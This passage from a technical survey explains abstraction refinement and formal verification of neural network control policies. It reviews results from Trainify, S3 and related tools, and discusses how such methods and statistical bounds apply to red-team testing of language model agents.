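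| Abstraction | Does it keep all real behaviours? | Is it cheap to search? | How can testers check a failure? | What does a false failure reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes, if each merge can only raise the output | Often, though the network may grow before it shrinks | Run the original network once | The neurons that merging distorted most |
| State space | Yes, if the model includes every possible transition | Only while there are few groups | Find a matching run and compare it with the policy's choices | The states that belong in separate groups |
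| Environment | Only with a proven limit on the model's error | Yes, speed is usually the reason for using it | Repeat the run on the real system or a faithful copy | The first response that differs |
| Class of inputs | Only if the classes cover every input and the verdict on each is reliable | Descriptions are easy to write but hard to judge | Construct a matching input, which may be impossible | Usually little |
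| Activations | Only if the search covers every activation that an input can produce | Yes, because activations vary continuously | Find an input with the same effect, which may not exist | Usually little |

Simplifying the network gives the clearest answers, since one run settles any suspected failure, but each answer concerns a single decision.

Grouping states extends the proof to whole runs, provided engineers can describe everything the environment might do. It also works for policies that choose their actions at random, as language models usually do. For each group, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the policy chooses each action. The true probability in every state of the group lies between these bounds, so the abstraction includes all of the policy's behaviour over the number of steps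 it covers.

A simplified environment usually lacks some real behaviours, but *Neural Abstractions* (2023) avoids this when engineers know the exact equations of motion. The method trains a network to imitate the equations at sample points, then a certifier searches for any point where the network is not close enough to them. If it finds one, the method adds samples and trains the network further. Once the certifier proves that no such points remain, a verifier can safely search the network in place of the equations. Nobody has such equations for a website or a customer, so testers can only compare real responses with those of the simplified version.

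When the abstraction is a class of inputs, the check is the weak step, as with the RSA-2048 description. Even if a tester finds an input in the class and the model behaves well on it, that result gives little guidance on how to divide the class.

Activations present a similar problem, since there may be no prompt that produces a given harmful activation. For a small network, a verifier can calculate ranges that contain every activation an input could produce, which gives an over-approximation. Red teams that work on language models instead search near the activations they have observed, so their search isn't guaranteed to cover every activation a prompt could produce. Ruling out one activation also leaves nearby ones untested.

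A model of the environment is the most practical choice for a language model agent. Testers give up proof, but they can often check a failure and find the rule that needs correcting.

### How many predicates to use

Someone who groups states must also decide how finely to divide them. In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues supplied the predicates by hand and varied how many they used. Each predicate compared one variable with a threshold. The researchers added thresholds by repeatedly halving the gaps between existing ones until the abstraction distinguished every value.

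Building the abstraction was typically fastest with an intermediate number of predicates. On the two blocks problems, the shortest build times came with 40% and 56% of the full set. With those predicates, the abstraction left out the cost of moving blocks but captured everything else exactly.

With too few predicates, each query about the network is hard to solve because it covers a wide range of inputs. Suppose a neuron's sum is x − 4. If a group contains values of x from 0 to 9, the sum can be positive or negative, and the solver may have to consider both cases. If the group contains only values from 5 to 9, the sum is always positive and the solver needs to consider only one case. With 20 neurons whose sums could have either sign, there are about a million combinations of cases, compared with 32 for five such neurons.

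With too many predicates, each query is easier but there are far more groups. One threshold on each of eight variables gives up to 256 groups. Three thresholds on each give up to 65,536, and seven give almost 17 million.

Adding predicates can reduce the verifier's work at first, because finer groups remove false paths and so leave fewer groups to visit. Fixing the policy strengthens this effect by removing moves the policy never makes. With large predicate sets, verifying the environment with the policy was sometimes faster than verifying the environment alone, even though every query then had to include the network.

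The fastest abstraction may be too coarse to prove anything. On Racetrack, in which a car must avoid walls, the method proved no start state safe until it had added every predicate, which made the abstraction identical to the real system. Listing every state the policy could reach took less than a second. On the blocks problems, however, the fastest abstractions were also fine enough to prove every start state safe.

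CEGAR can find a suitable number of predicates without trying every possibility. The 2023 version by Vinzent and colleagues starts with no predicates, which is where queries are hardest, but it can stop as soon as it has enough for a verdict.

### Training a policy on groups

A finished policy may choose different actions for states in the same group, so each query has to include the network. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training the policy on groups from the start.

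One of Trainify's tasks is Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a hilltop. Its state consists of a position from −1.2 to 0.6 and a velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Trainify divides each range into intervals, and each combination of a position interval and a velocity interval forms a box. Ten intervals per variable would give 100 boxes.

An ordinary network for this task has two inputs, the position and the velocity. Trainify's network has four, the lower and upper ends of each interval. Every state in a box therefore produces the same input and the same action. During training, the simulator applies that action to the car's exact state, and the usual learning algorithm adjusts the network according to the reward.

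For verification, the trained policy is equivalent to a finite table with one action for each box. The verifier runs the network once per box to fill in the table and doesn't need to analyse the weights. It then uses the equations of motion to work out where each action can lead. For Mountain Car, these are

new position = position + velocity

new velocity = velocity + action − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position).

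Take a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose that the action is 0.001. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. The verifier adds a transition to every box that overlaps these ranges. (The paper prints a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not match its own formula and would leave out some real transitions.)

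The result is an over-approximation as long as the ranges are correct. Trainify finds the ends of each range with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, so the guarantee depends on it finding the true extremes. A standard model checker can then test requirements on the boxes, including requirements that something eventually happens.

If a requirement fails, the model checker returns a box where it fails, and Trainify splits that box in half. It cuts only along variables that appear in the requirement, because halving every variable would create 2^n pieces for n variables. The requirement that the car eventually reach the hilltop involves only position, so the example box becomes one box with positions from 0 to 0.1 and another with positions from 0.1 to 0.2, both with the original velocities. Training then resumes on the new set of boxes, and the policy can learn a different action for each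 half. This repeats until the policy meets every requirement.

This rule can produce an unhelpful split. If the car fails only when it enters the box slowly, splitting by position leaves slow and fast cars in the same box. Retraining may still produce an action that works for both, but the split has not made that easier.

Trainify also omits the CEGAR step that checks whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that this check would require knowing which start state leads to the failure, which cannot be recovered from the boxes. They accept the extra rounds of training because finer boxes can improve the policy's performance. This makes sense for developers who will change the policy anyway, but it is less useful for a red team, because the loop never separates the policy's real failures from those introduced by the boxes.

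### Results on six control tasks

In 2022, Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with ordinary training on six tasks. B1 and B2 are standard test systems with a target region, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. Where the table gives two rewards, they are for a smaller and a larger network. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Requirements | Reward with Trainify | Reward with ordinary training | Trainify's verification time in seconds |
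|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the hilltop; move fast enough near position 0.2 | −112, −110 | −116, −111 | 5.9 to 29.1 |
| Pendulum | Keep the angle within 90 degrees either way | −131 | −133 | 1.2 |
| CartPole | Keep the cart in bounds and the pole up for a set time | 500 | 500 | 3,266 |
| B1 | Reach the target; stay in bounds | −120, −117 | −120, −118 | 3.8 to 89 |
| B2 | Reach the target; stay in bounds until then | −29, −27 | −26, −24 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
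| Tora | Stay in bounds for a set time | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1,132 and 1,242 |

Trainify's rewards were slightly higher in four of the ten comparisons, equal in four and slightly lower in two. Its policies also lost reward more slowly when the researchers added moderate noise to the state, because a small change often leaves the state in the same box.

Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and requirement. The researchers checked the ordinary policies with Verisig 2.0, a leading tool at the time, which verified eight combinations, could not decide two and did not support the other six. In simulations, ordinary policies broke their requirements in three of the eight unresolved cases. But the two sets of policies were checked with different verifiers, so the gap between 16 and eight reflects the tools as well as the policies.

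The verifier uses the network only to fill in a table, so a larger network adds little to verification time. When the researchers increased each layer of the Mountain Car network from 16 neurons to 200, Trainify's time to verify that the car reaches the hilltop rose from 26.8 seconds to 29.1, while Verisig's rose from 45.5 seconds to 3,709. But Verisig was faster on B1, taking 4.6 seconds to verify one requirement for the smaller network, compared with 89 for Trainify.

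Training itself was usually slower. On Tora, each round took about twice as long as ordinary training, so a policy that needs several rounds takes even longer.

### The problem of a finished agent

The main objection to Trainify is that it verifies only policies built for the purpose. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use its verifier on ordinary policies, because those policies don't assign a single action to each box. A red team usually receives a finished agent, and retraining it would produce a different one.

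Rounding each observation to the middle of its box would also give one action per box. But any proof would then apply to the agent with rounded observations, which might perform much worse than the original. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) builds the grouping into the network as an extra layer after the input, but developers have to train the policy with that layer.

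*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works with policies that are already trained. It divides the state space until the policy either always or never chooses a given action in each piece, or until the pieces reach a minimum size. Jin and colleagues consider this computationally demanding, because every division requires new bounds on the network's output. Trainify avoids that computation by restricting which policies it can verify.

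### Placing the boundaries by gradient

Another approach keeps the number of boxes fixed and looks for the best places to put their boundaries. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) do this in *S3* by gradient descent, the method that usually trains neural networks. They minimise how far runs in the abstraction can stray from real ones. Calculating this distance exactly took 2.4 to 84 seconds per abstraction, so they use an estimate that takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

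For each box, the estimate follows one real run from the centre and a growing region that contains the possible abstract runs. The error at each step is

radius of the region + distance from its centre to the real run.

The method uses a smooth version of the maximum to combine the largest errors across steps and boxes, so the total changes gradually as a boundary moves. A poor estimate can lead to a poor choice of boundaries, but it cannot make the abstraction unsound, because wherever the boundaries lie, the method calculates each box's transitions from a linear approximation and a proven limit on its error.

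Peper and colleagues compared their method with CEGAR on a simple spiral system, a vehicle with a hand-designed controller, and Mountain Car with a pretrained neural controller. CEGAR began with a slightly coarser grid and used the remaining boxes to split cells along false counterexamples. The table gives the share of truly satisfactory states each method verified and the total time.

| System | Boxes | Verified by CEGAR | Verified by gradient method | CEGAR time | Gradient time |
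|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 4,900 | 91.6% | 87.2% | 8.6 s | 0.15 s |
| Spiral | 10,000 | 93.9% | 93.2% | 24.2 s | 0.30 s |
| Vehicle | 125,000 | 23.4% | 24.9% | 1,924 s | 140 s |
| Vehicle | 1,000,000 | 45.2% | 78.6% | 4,262 s | 1,098 s |
| Mountain Car | 4,900 | 13.0% | 23.4% | 97.1 s | 12.1 s |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 43.6% | 30.0% | 123.5 s | 22.9 s |

CEGAR was the slowest method in every test because it repeatedly rebuilds, checks and refines the abstraction. It still verified the most in three of the six tests, even counting an older method by Weber, Rungger and Reissig that adjusts only the overall shape of the boxes. On Mountain Car, the only system with a learned controller, CEGAR did worst with the smaller grid and best with the larger one.

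The gradient method reduces error across the whole abstraction, while CEGAR concentrates on the paths that prevent a proof. Peper and colleagues suggest combining them, with CEGAR making the final splits. But even the best result on Mountain Car left more than half of the satisfactory states unverified, although the task has only two variables and its equations are known exactly.

### Predicates for language

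The states in all these experiments are numeric. A threshold on a number is a useful predicate because nearby values often lead to similar behaviour. A language model agent's state includes a transcript, and text has no comparable scale. Adding the one word "don't" to "refund the lamp" reverses the instruction, while a complete paraphrase may change nothing that matters.

Exact predicates about text are easy to define but seldom capture the right distinction. "The message contains the word 'refund'" is easy to check, but it misses a customer who asks for their money back. "The customer has authorised the payment" is closer to what matters, but it requires judgement, and two judges may put the same transcript in different groups. No solver can work out every transition between groups that depend on meaning. Testers can sample transcripts from a group instead, but they may miss some transitions,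 so the resulting abstraction is not guaranteed to be an over-approximation.

Open-ended tools remove another source of predicates. In the planning problems, the verifier derives many predicates from the formulas that describe each action's effects. An agent with a command line can write a new program at any step, and nobody has a formula for the effects of every possible program or for how a person will answer an email. Some of the environment is still stored as structured data, such as the amount already refunded, and this data can supply predicates even if the conversation has no natural divisions.

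Refinement is also harder, because witness splitting compares two states variable by variable, and two transcripts may differ in hundreds of words, most of them irrelevant. In their follow-up on choosing variables, Vinzent and colleagues adapted VeriX, which finds the parts of an image or text that a network's decision depends on. VeriX uses a solver to prove that changing the other parts, within a set limit, cannot alter the decision. Such solvers are far from able to handle large language models, so a tester would have to edit the transcript and rerun the agent many times. The results could suggest a useful predicate but would not prove that the other words are irrelevant.

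In practice, people choose the categories for language model agents. A list such as CART's 12 risk categories mostly covers harms people have already thought of, and may not match the features that change the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent fails if and only if a message quotes one of its earlier replies, and 1% of the tests in every category contain such a quotation. Each category then has a failure rate of about 1%, so a search that favours weak categories has no basis for choosing between them. Grouping the same tests by whether they contain a quotation would give one group where the agent always fails and another where it never does.

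A missing category does more harm in red teaming than a missing predicate does in an over-approximation. The missing predicate can cause false alarms, but it cannot hide a failure. A red team tries some inputs from each category and assumes the rest are similar. If a category mixes inputs that the agent treats differently, the team may never try the ones that cause a failure.

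## When the loop stops and what stopping shows

A red team can always test one more input, so it has to choose when to stop. On a finite system, CEGAR stops by itself, with either a proof of safety or a real failure. The argument for this rests on three premises:

- The system has a finite number of states, N.
- Every refinement separates at least two states that shared a group, and no later step puts them back together.
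- Each round ends, because both the search of the abstraction and the check of the counterexample finish.

A system with N states can have at most N groups, because each group contains at least one state. Every refinement adds at least one group, so the loop can make at most N − 1 refinements, even if it starts with a single group. If it reaches that limit, every group contains one state, and the abstraction is the system itself, which has no spurious failures. In the ten-state example, the limit is nine refinements. Witness splitting needed two, counting the one that added "x is 9", and concretization exclusion needed seven.

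Termination and soundness together make the method complete, meaning that it eventually returns a correct verdict of safe or unsafe.

### How the methods meet the premises

Clarke and colleagues split a group of states by separating its dead-end states from its bad states. Neither set can be empty, because some run reaches the group and the abstraction has a transition from it to the next group. Every split therefore separates at least two states, and since a circuit has finitely many states, the splitting must end. The termination theorem covers requirements whose counterexamples are single paths or loops.

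Vinzent and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their 2023 policy verifier. The verifier has finitely many states because every variable is an integer within a fixed range. The second premise is harder to prove because each step of an abstract path has its own witness. The witness for one step leads into the group that contains the next witness, but often to a different state in that group. The new predicates may separate that state from the next witness. If they don't do so at any step, they separate the first witness from the start state of the run that the tool tested, so at least two states that shared a group are always separated.

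This argument holds even though the tool tests only one run per round and may at first dismiss a real failure. An abstract path specifies the outcome of every action, so once refinement leaves a single start state in the path's first group, only one run can match the path and the test is exact.

The third premise may fail when the system is probabilistic, because a counterexample is then a set of abstract paths, and there may be infinitely many to collect. Suppose each pass around a loop has a 1% chance of ending in an unsafe state. The path that fails on the first pass has a probability of 0.01, the next 0.0099, and so on forever. If the bound is 0.5, the first 69 paths together exceed it. But if too few of them share a start state, the tool could keep adding less and less likely paths.

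To prevent this, Vinzent and colleagues set a minimum path probability of 0.00001 in their 2026 experiments. The tool stops adding paths once their total probability exceeds the bound and the least likely path falls below the minimum, which in this example happens at the 689th path. This must happen eventually because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 100,000 paths can reach the minimum. The tool may then treat a real counterexample as spurious, but this only leads to further refinement. The minimum did not affect the largest path sets, because the tool collected them while it was still trying to exceed the bound.

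CEGAR-NN has a much lower limit. It does all its merging first and then only restores neurons, and each restoration splits one merged set in two. For an ACAS Xu network, labelling produces up to 1,200 hidden neurons, and full merging leaves at most four in each of the six layers, or 24 in total. At most 1,176 restorations are therefore possible before the network computes the same function as the original. Elboher and colleagues add that the solver must be guaranteed to finish each query.

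The same reasoning applies to a loop in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), which treats a growing set of neurons exactly and approximates the rest. Each spurious input identifies neurons to add to the exact set, so the loop cannot have more rounds than the network has neurons.

### Limits too high to matter

A finite limit may still be useless in practice. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, and that many refinements would take about 317 years at one per second.

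Lowering the limit on refinements would not necessarily help. If every predicate is a threshold on a single variable, nine thresholds can separate all of a variable's values, so 90 refinements are enough to separate all ten billion states. The abstraction would then have ten billion groups, and the verifier might have to search them all.

The rounds can also be very slow. On the seven policies it left unresolved, witness splitting completed between 4 and 36 rounds in 12 hours. Its two safety proofs for the 8-puzzle took 66 and 72 rounds, although the tiles alone have 362,880 possible arrangements.

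The limit is therefore a poor guide to how long the loop will take. The Fujitsu design had about 10^150 possible states, and three refinements were enough. An ACAS Xu network never needs more than 1,176 restorations, but CEGAR-NN did not solve 32 of the 90 queries in its main comparison within 20 hours each.

For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of 1,000 tokens is

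(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000.

A billion tests per second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10^25 texts. Grouping texts could in principle avoid listing them all, as it did for the Fujitsu design, but it would require an exact way to work out which groups lead to which others.

### Infinitely many states

Suppose a program starts with x at 0 and adds 2 at every step, and the state where x is 7 is unsafe. The program is safe because x is always even. A verifier that works backwards from 7 first separates 5, because 5 leads to 7, and then separates 3 and 1. If x cannot be negative, the proof is then complete. If x can be any integer, the verifier continues with −1, −3 and so on without end. The predicate "x is even" would complete the proof at once, but the verifier may never find it.

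*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) notes that this kind of refinement is not complete when states fall into infinitely many classes with different future behaviour. Here, every odd number up to 7 forms its own class because each takes a different number of steps to reach 7.

A better choice of predicates cannot solve the problem in general. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a ReLU network will reach a given set of states. This holds even with whole-number weights, a single start state and an environment that adds no complexity. One version of the proof uses a network with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. For some classes of system, a procedure can eventually find any reachable failure, but it may run forever if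 there is none. The result does not apply to the policy verifier because the verifier's variables have fixed ranges.

Even for a single decision, a verifier can keep splitting a region of continuous inputs forever. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, avoid this by accepting a small tolerance. Their tool, Charon, checks whether a network gives every input in a region the same label. It searches for a misclassified input and, if it finds none, tries to prove that none exists. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two and repeats both steps on each part. Without the tolerance, the search might keep missing a real failure however small the region became, and no proof could succeed on a region that contained one.

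Charon therefore also reports an input if the expected label's score exceeds the next-best score by no more than a chosen amount, δ. The process then always ends if each split makes both parts smaller than the original region by at least a fixed factor, and the size of the abstract output is at most proportional to the size of the region.

For example, suppose a region has one input and a width of 1, each split halves the width, and the lead in the abstraction varies by at most ten times the width. With δ at 0.01, ten splits reduce the width to 1/1,024 and the variation to less than 0.0098. Charon then tests an input in the piece and reports it if the lead there is at most 0.01. Otherwise, the lead is above zero throughout the piece, so the proof succeeds.

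A verdict of "verified" is still a strict proof, but a reported failure may be only a near miss. Running the network on the reported input shows whether the failure is real. Even with the tolerance, the process can be slow. If the range of each input variable is halved ten times, one variable may need 1,024 pieces and ten variables may need about 10^30.

A simpler solution is to limit the splitting directly. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) divides a learned controller's inputs into boxes to answer questions such as when the controller moves at low speed. It stops splitting at a minimum box size or a maximum number of refinements. Because the boxes over-approximate the controller's behaviour, the answer includes every situation that fits the question but may also include some that do not.

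### Surrogates, sampled policies and updates

A surrogate may still predict a false failure after being refitted to correct it. Suppose a device's error must stay below 2, and test runs at settings 0 and 5 give errors of 1.0 and 1.9. A straight line through these points predicts 2.8 at setting 10, but the real error there is 1.9. The best-fitting line through all three points still predicts 2.05 at setting 10, so the next search returns the same false failure. No theorem limits how many rounds of refitting the tool by Menghi and colleagues might take, so it needs a budget of runs.

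Excluding each false input, as FlexiFal does, sets no limit either when the inputs are continuous.

The check is inconclusive when a policy samples its actions, as language models usually do. If a failure depends on five successive choices, each with a probability of 0.5, the agent reproduces it in only about 3% of runs, so one clean replay is weak evidence that the failure can't happen. A verifier can instead bound the probability of failure, but it needs a model from which to calculate that probability.

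The termination arguments also assume that the policy stays the same. If developers retrain it, the old predicates still define valid groups, but the verifier must recheck which moves the new policy makes between them. In the ten-state example, an update that made the policy jump from 2 would leave the predicate "x is below 7" usable but invalidate the safety proof.

When a network is updated, work from the earlier verification can still save time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that starts from the splits it made for the old network, adjusted according to how useful each one was. It then has to verify the updated network or find a counterexample. A language model agent also needs a new check when its instructions or tools change.

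### Four endings and what a tester can report

A search can end with a proof, a confirmed failure, an exhausted budget or a statistical bound.

| Ending | What the tester can report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | No run of the modelled system from the stated start states breaks the requirement | Whether the system is safe from other start states or in conditions the model leaves out |
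| Confirmed failure | The system can fail, with a run that demonstrates it | How often it fails and whether there are other failures |
| Exhausted budget | What the search covered and which suspected failures it left undecided | Whether the system is safe |
| Statistical bound | At a stated confidence, the failure rate is below a given limit for inputs drawn in the same way | How the system behaves on other inputs, including an attacker's |

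A report of a proof should name the version of the policy, the model of the environment, the requirement and the start states. The policy in the ten-state example is safe from 0, 1 and 2 but fails immediately from 7. Vinzent and colleagues note that their verifier has to run again for each new set of start states.

A confirmed failure needs fewer qualifications, because it doesn't depend on how the tester found it.

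A run that exhausts its budget may still prove a weaker result. If Charon verifies 900 of 1,024 pieces before time runs out, the requirement holds on those 900. If bounded model checking has ruled out failures in the first six steps, that result also remains valid. An unfinished search of a surrogate gives no such partial guarantee.

A statistical bound requires independent tests and a plan fixed in advance. For example, 299 clean runs limit the failure rate to 1% at 95% confidence. But suppose developers retrain an agent each time it fails this 299-run test, and 20 successive versions all still fail in 1% of runs. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The bound also doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose its next test.

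Statistical and formal answers can differ even when both are correct. A requirement to stay more than 10 centimetres from an obstacle fails formally if a car can stop at exactly 10 centimetres, although the chance of that may be zero. Bayani and Mitsch therefore let users ask either what a controller can do or what it usually does.

### Bounds from an unfinished search

Upper and lower bounds can make an unfinished search useful. The 2026 policy verifier keeps the best upper and lower bounds it has found on the probability of failure, so further work never widens the interval between them.

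For one policy that arranges four blocks, the tool ran out of time or memory after narrowing the risk to between 0.41 and 0.65. This is enough to reject the policy if the highest acceptable risk is 0.3 and to accept it if the limit is 0.7. If the limit is within the interval, such as 0.5, the result doesn't settle whether to accept the policy. For a policy with six blocks, the interval was 0.86 to 1, so the risk is too high for almost any reasonable use even though its exact value is unknown.

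The tool can even prove a bound by searching for an interval when it fails to prove that bound directly. For another four-block policy, Vinzent and colleagues set only the bound that the probability of failure was at most 0.5, and the tool could not prove it within its limits. When it searched for an interval instead, it proved the bound after 2,056 seconds, although it never finished narrowing the interval.

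More refinement does not always bring the bounds closer together. For systems with random behaviour, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) gives a sufficient condition, called vanishing ambiguity, for the loop to reach any desired precision in finite time. Roughly, the uncertainty caused by grouping states must disappear as the groups get smaller. Abstractions that give each transition probability as an interval do not guarantee this.

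A red team testing a language model agent usually has no sound abstraction that gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can combine confirmed failures with random tests. Suppose the agent always fails on a type of request that makes up 0.2% of its real use, and 299 independent runs drawn from real use finish without a failure. The team can then report a failure rate between 0.2% and 1%, provided it says that the upper figure is a statistical bound at 95% confidence.
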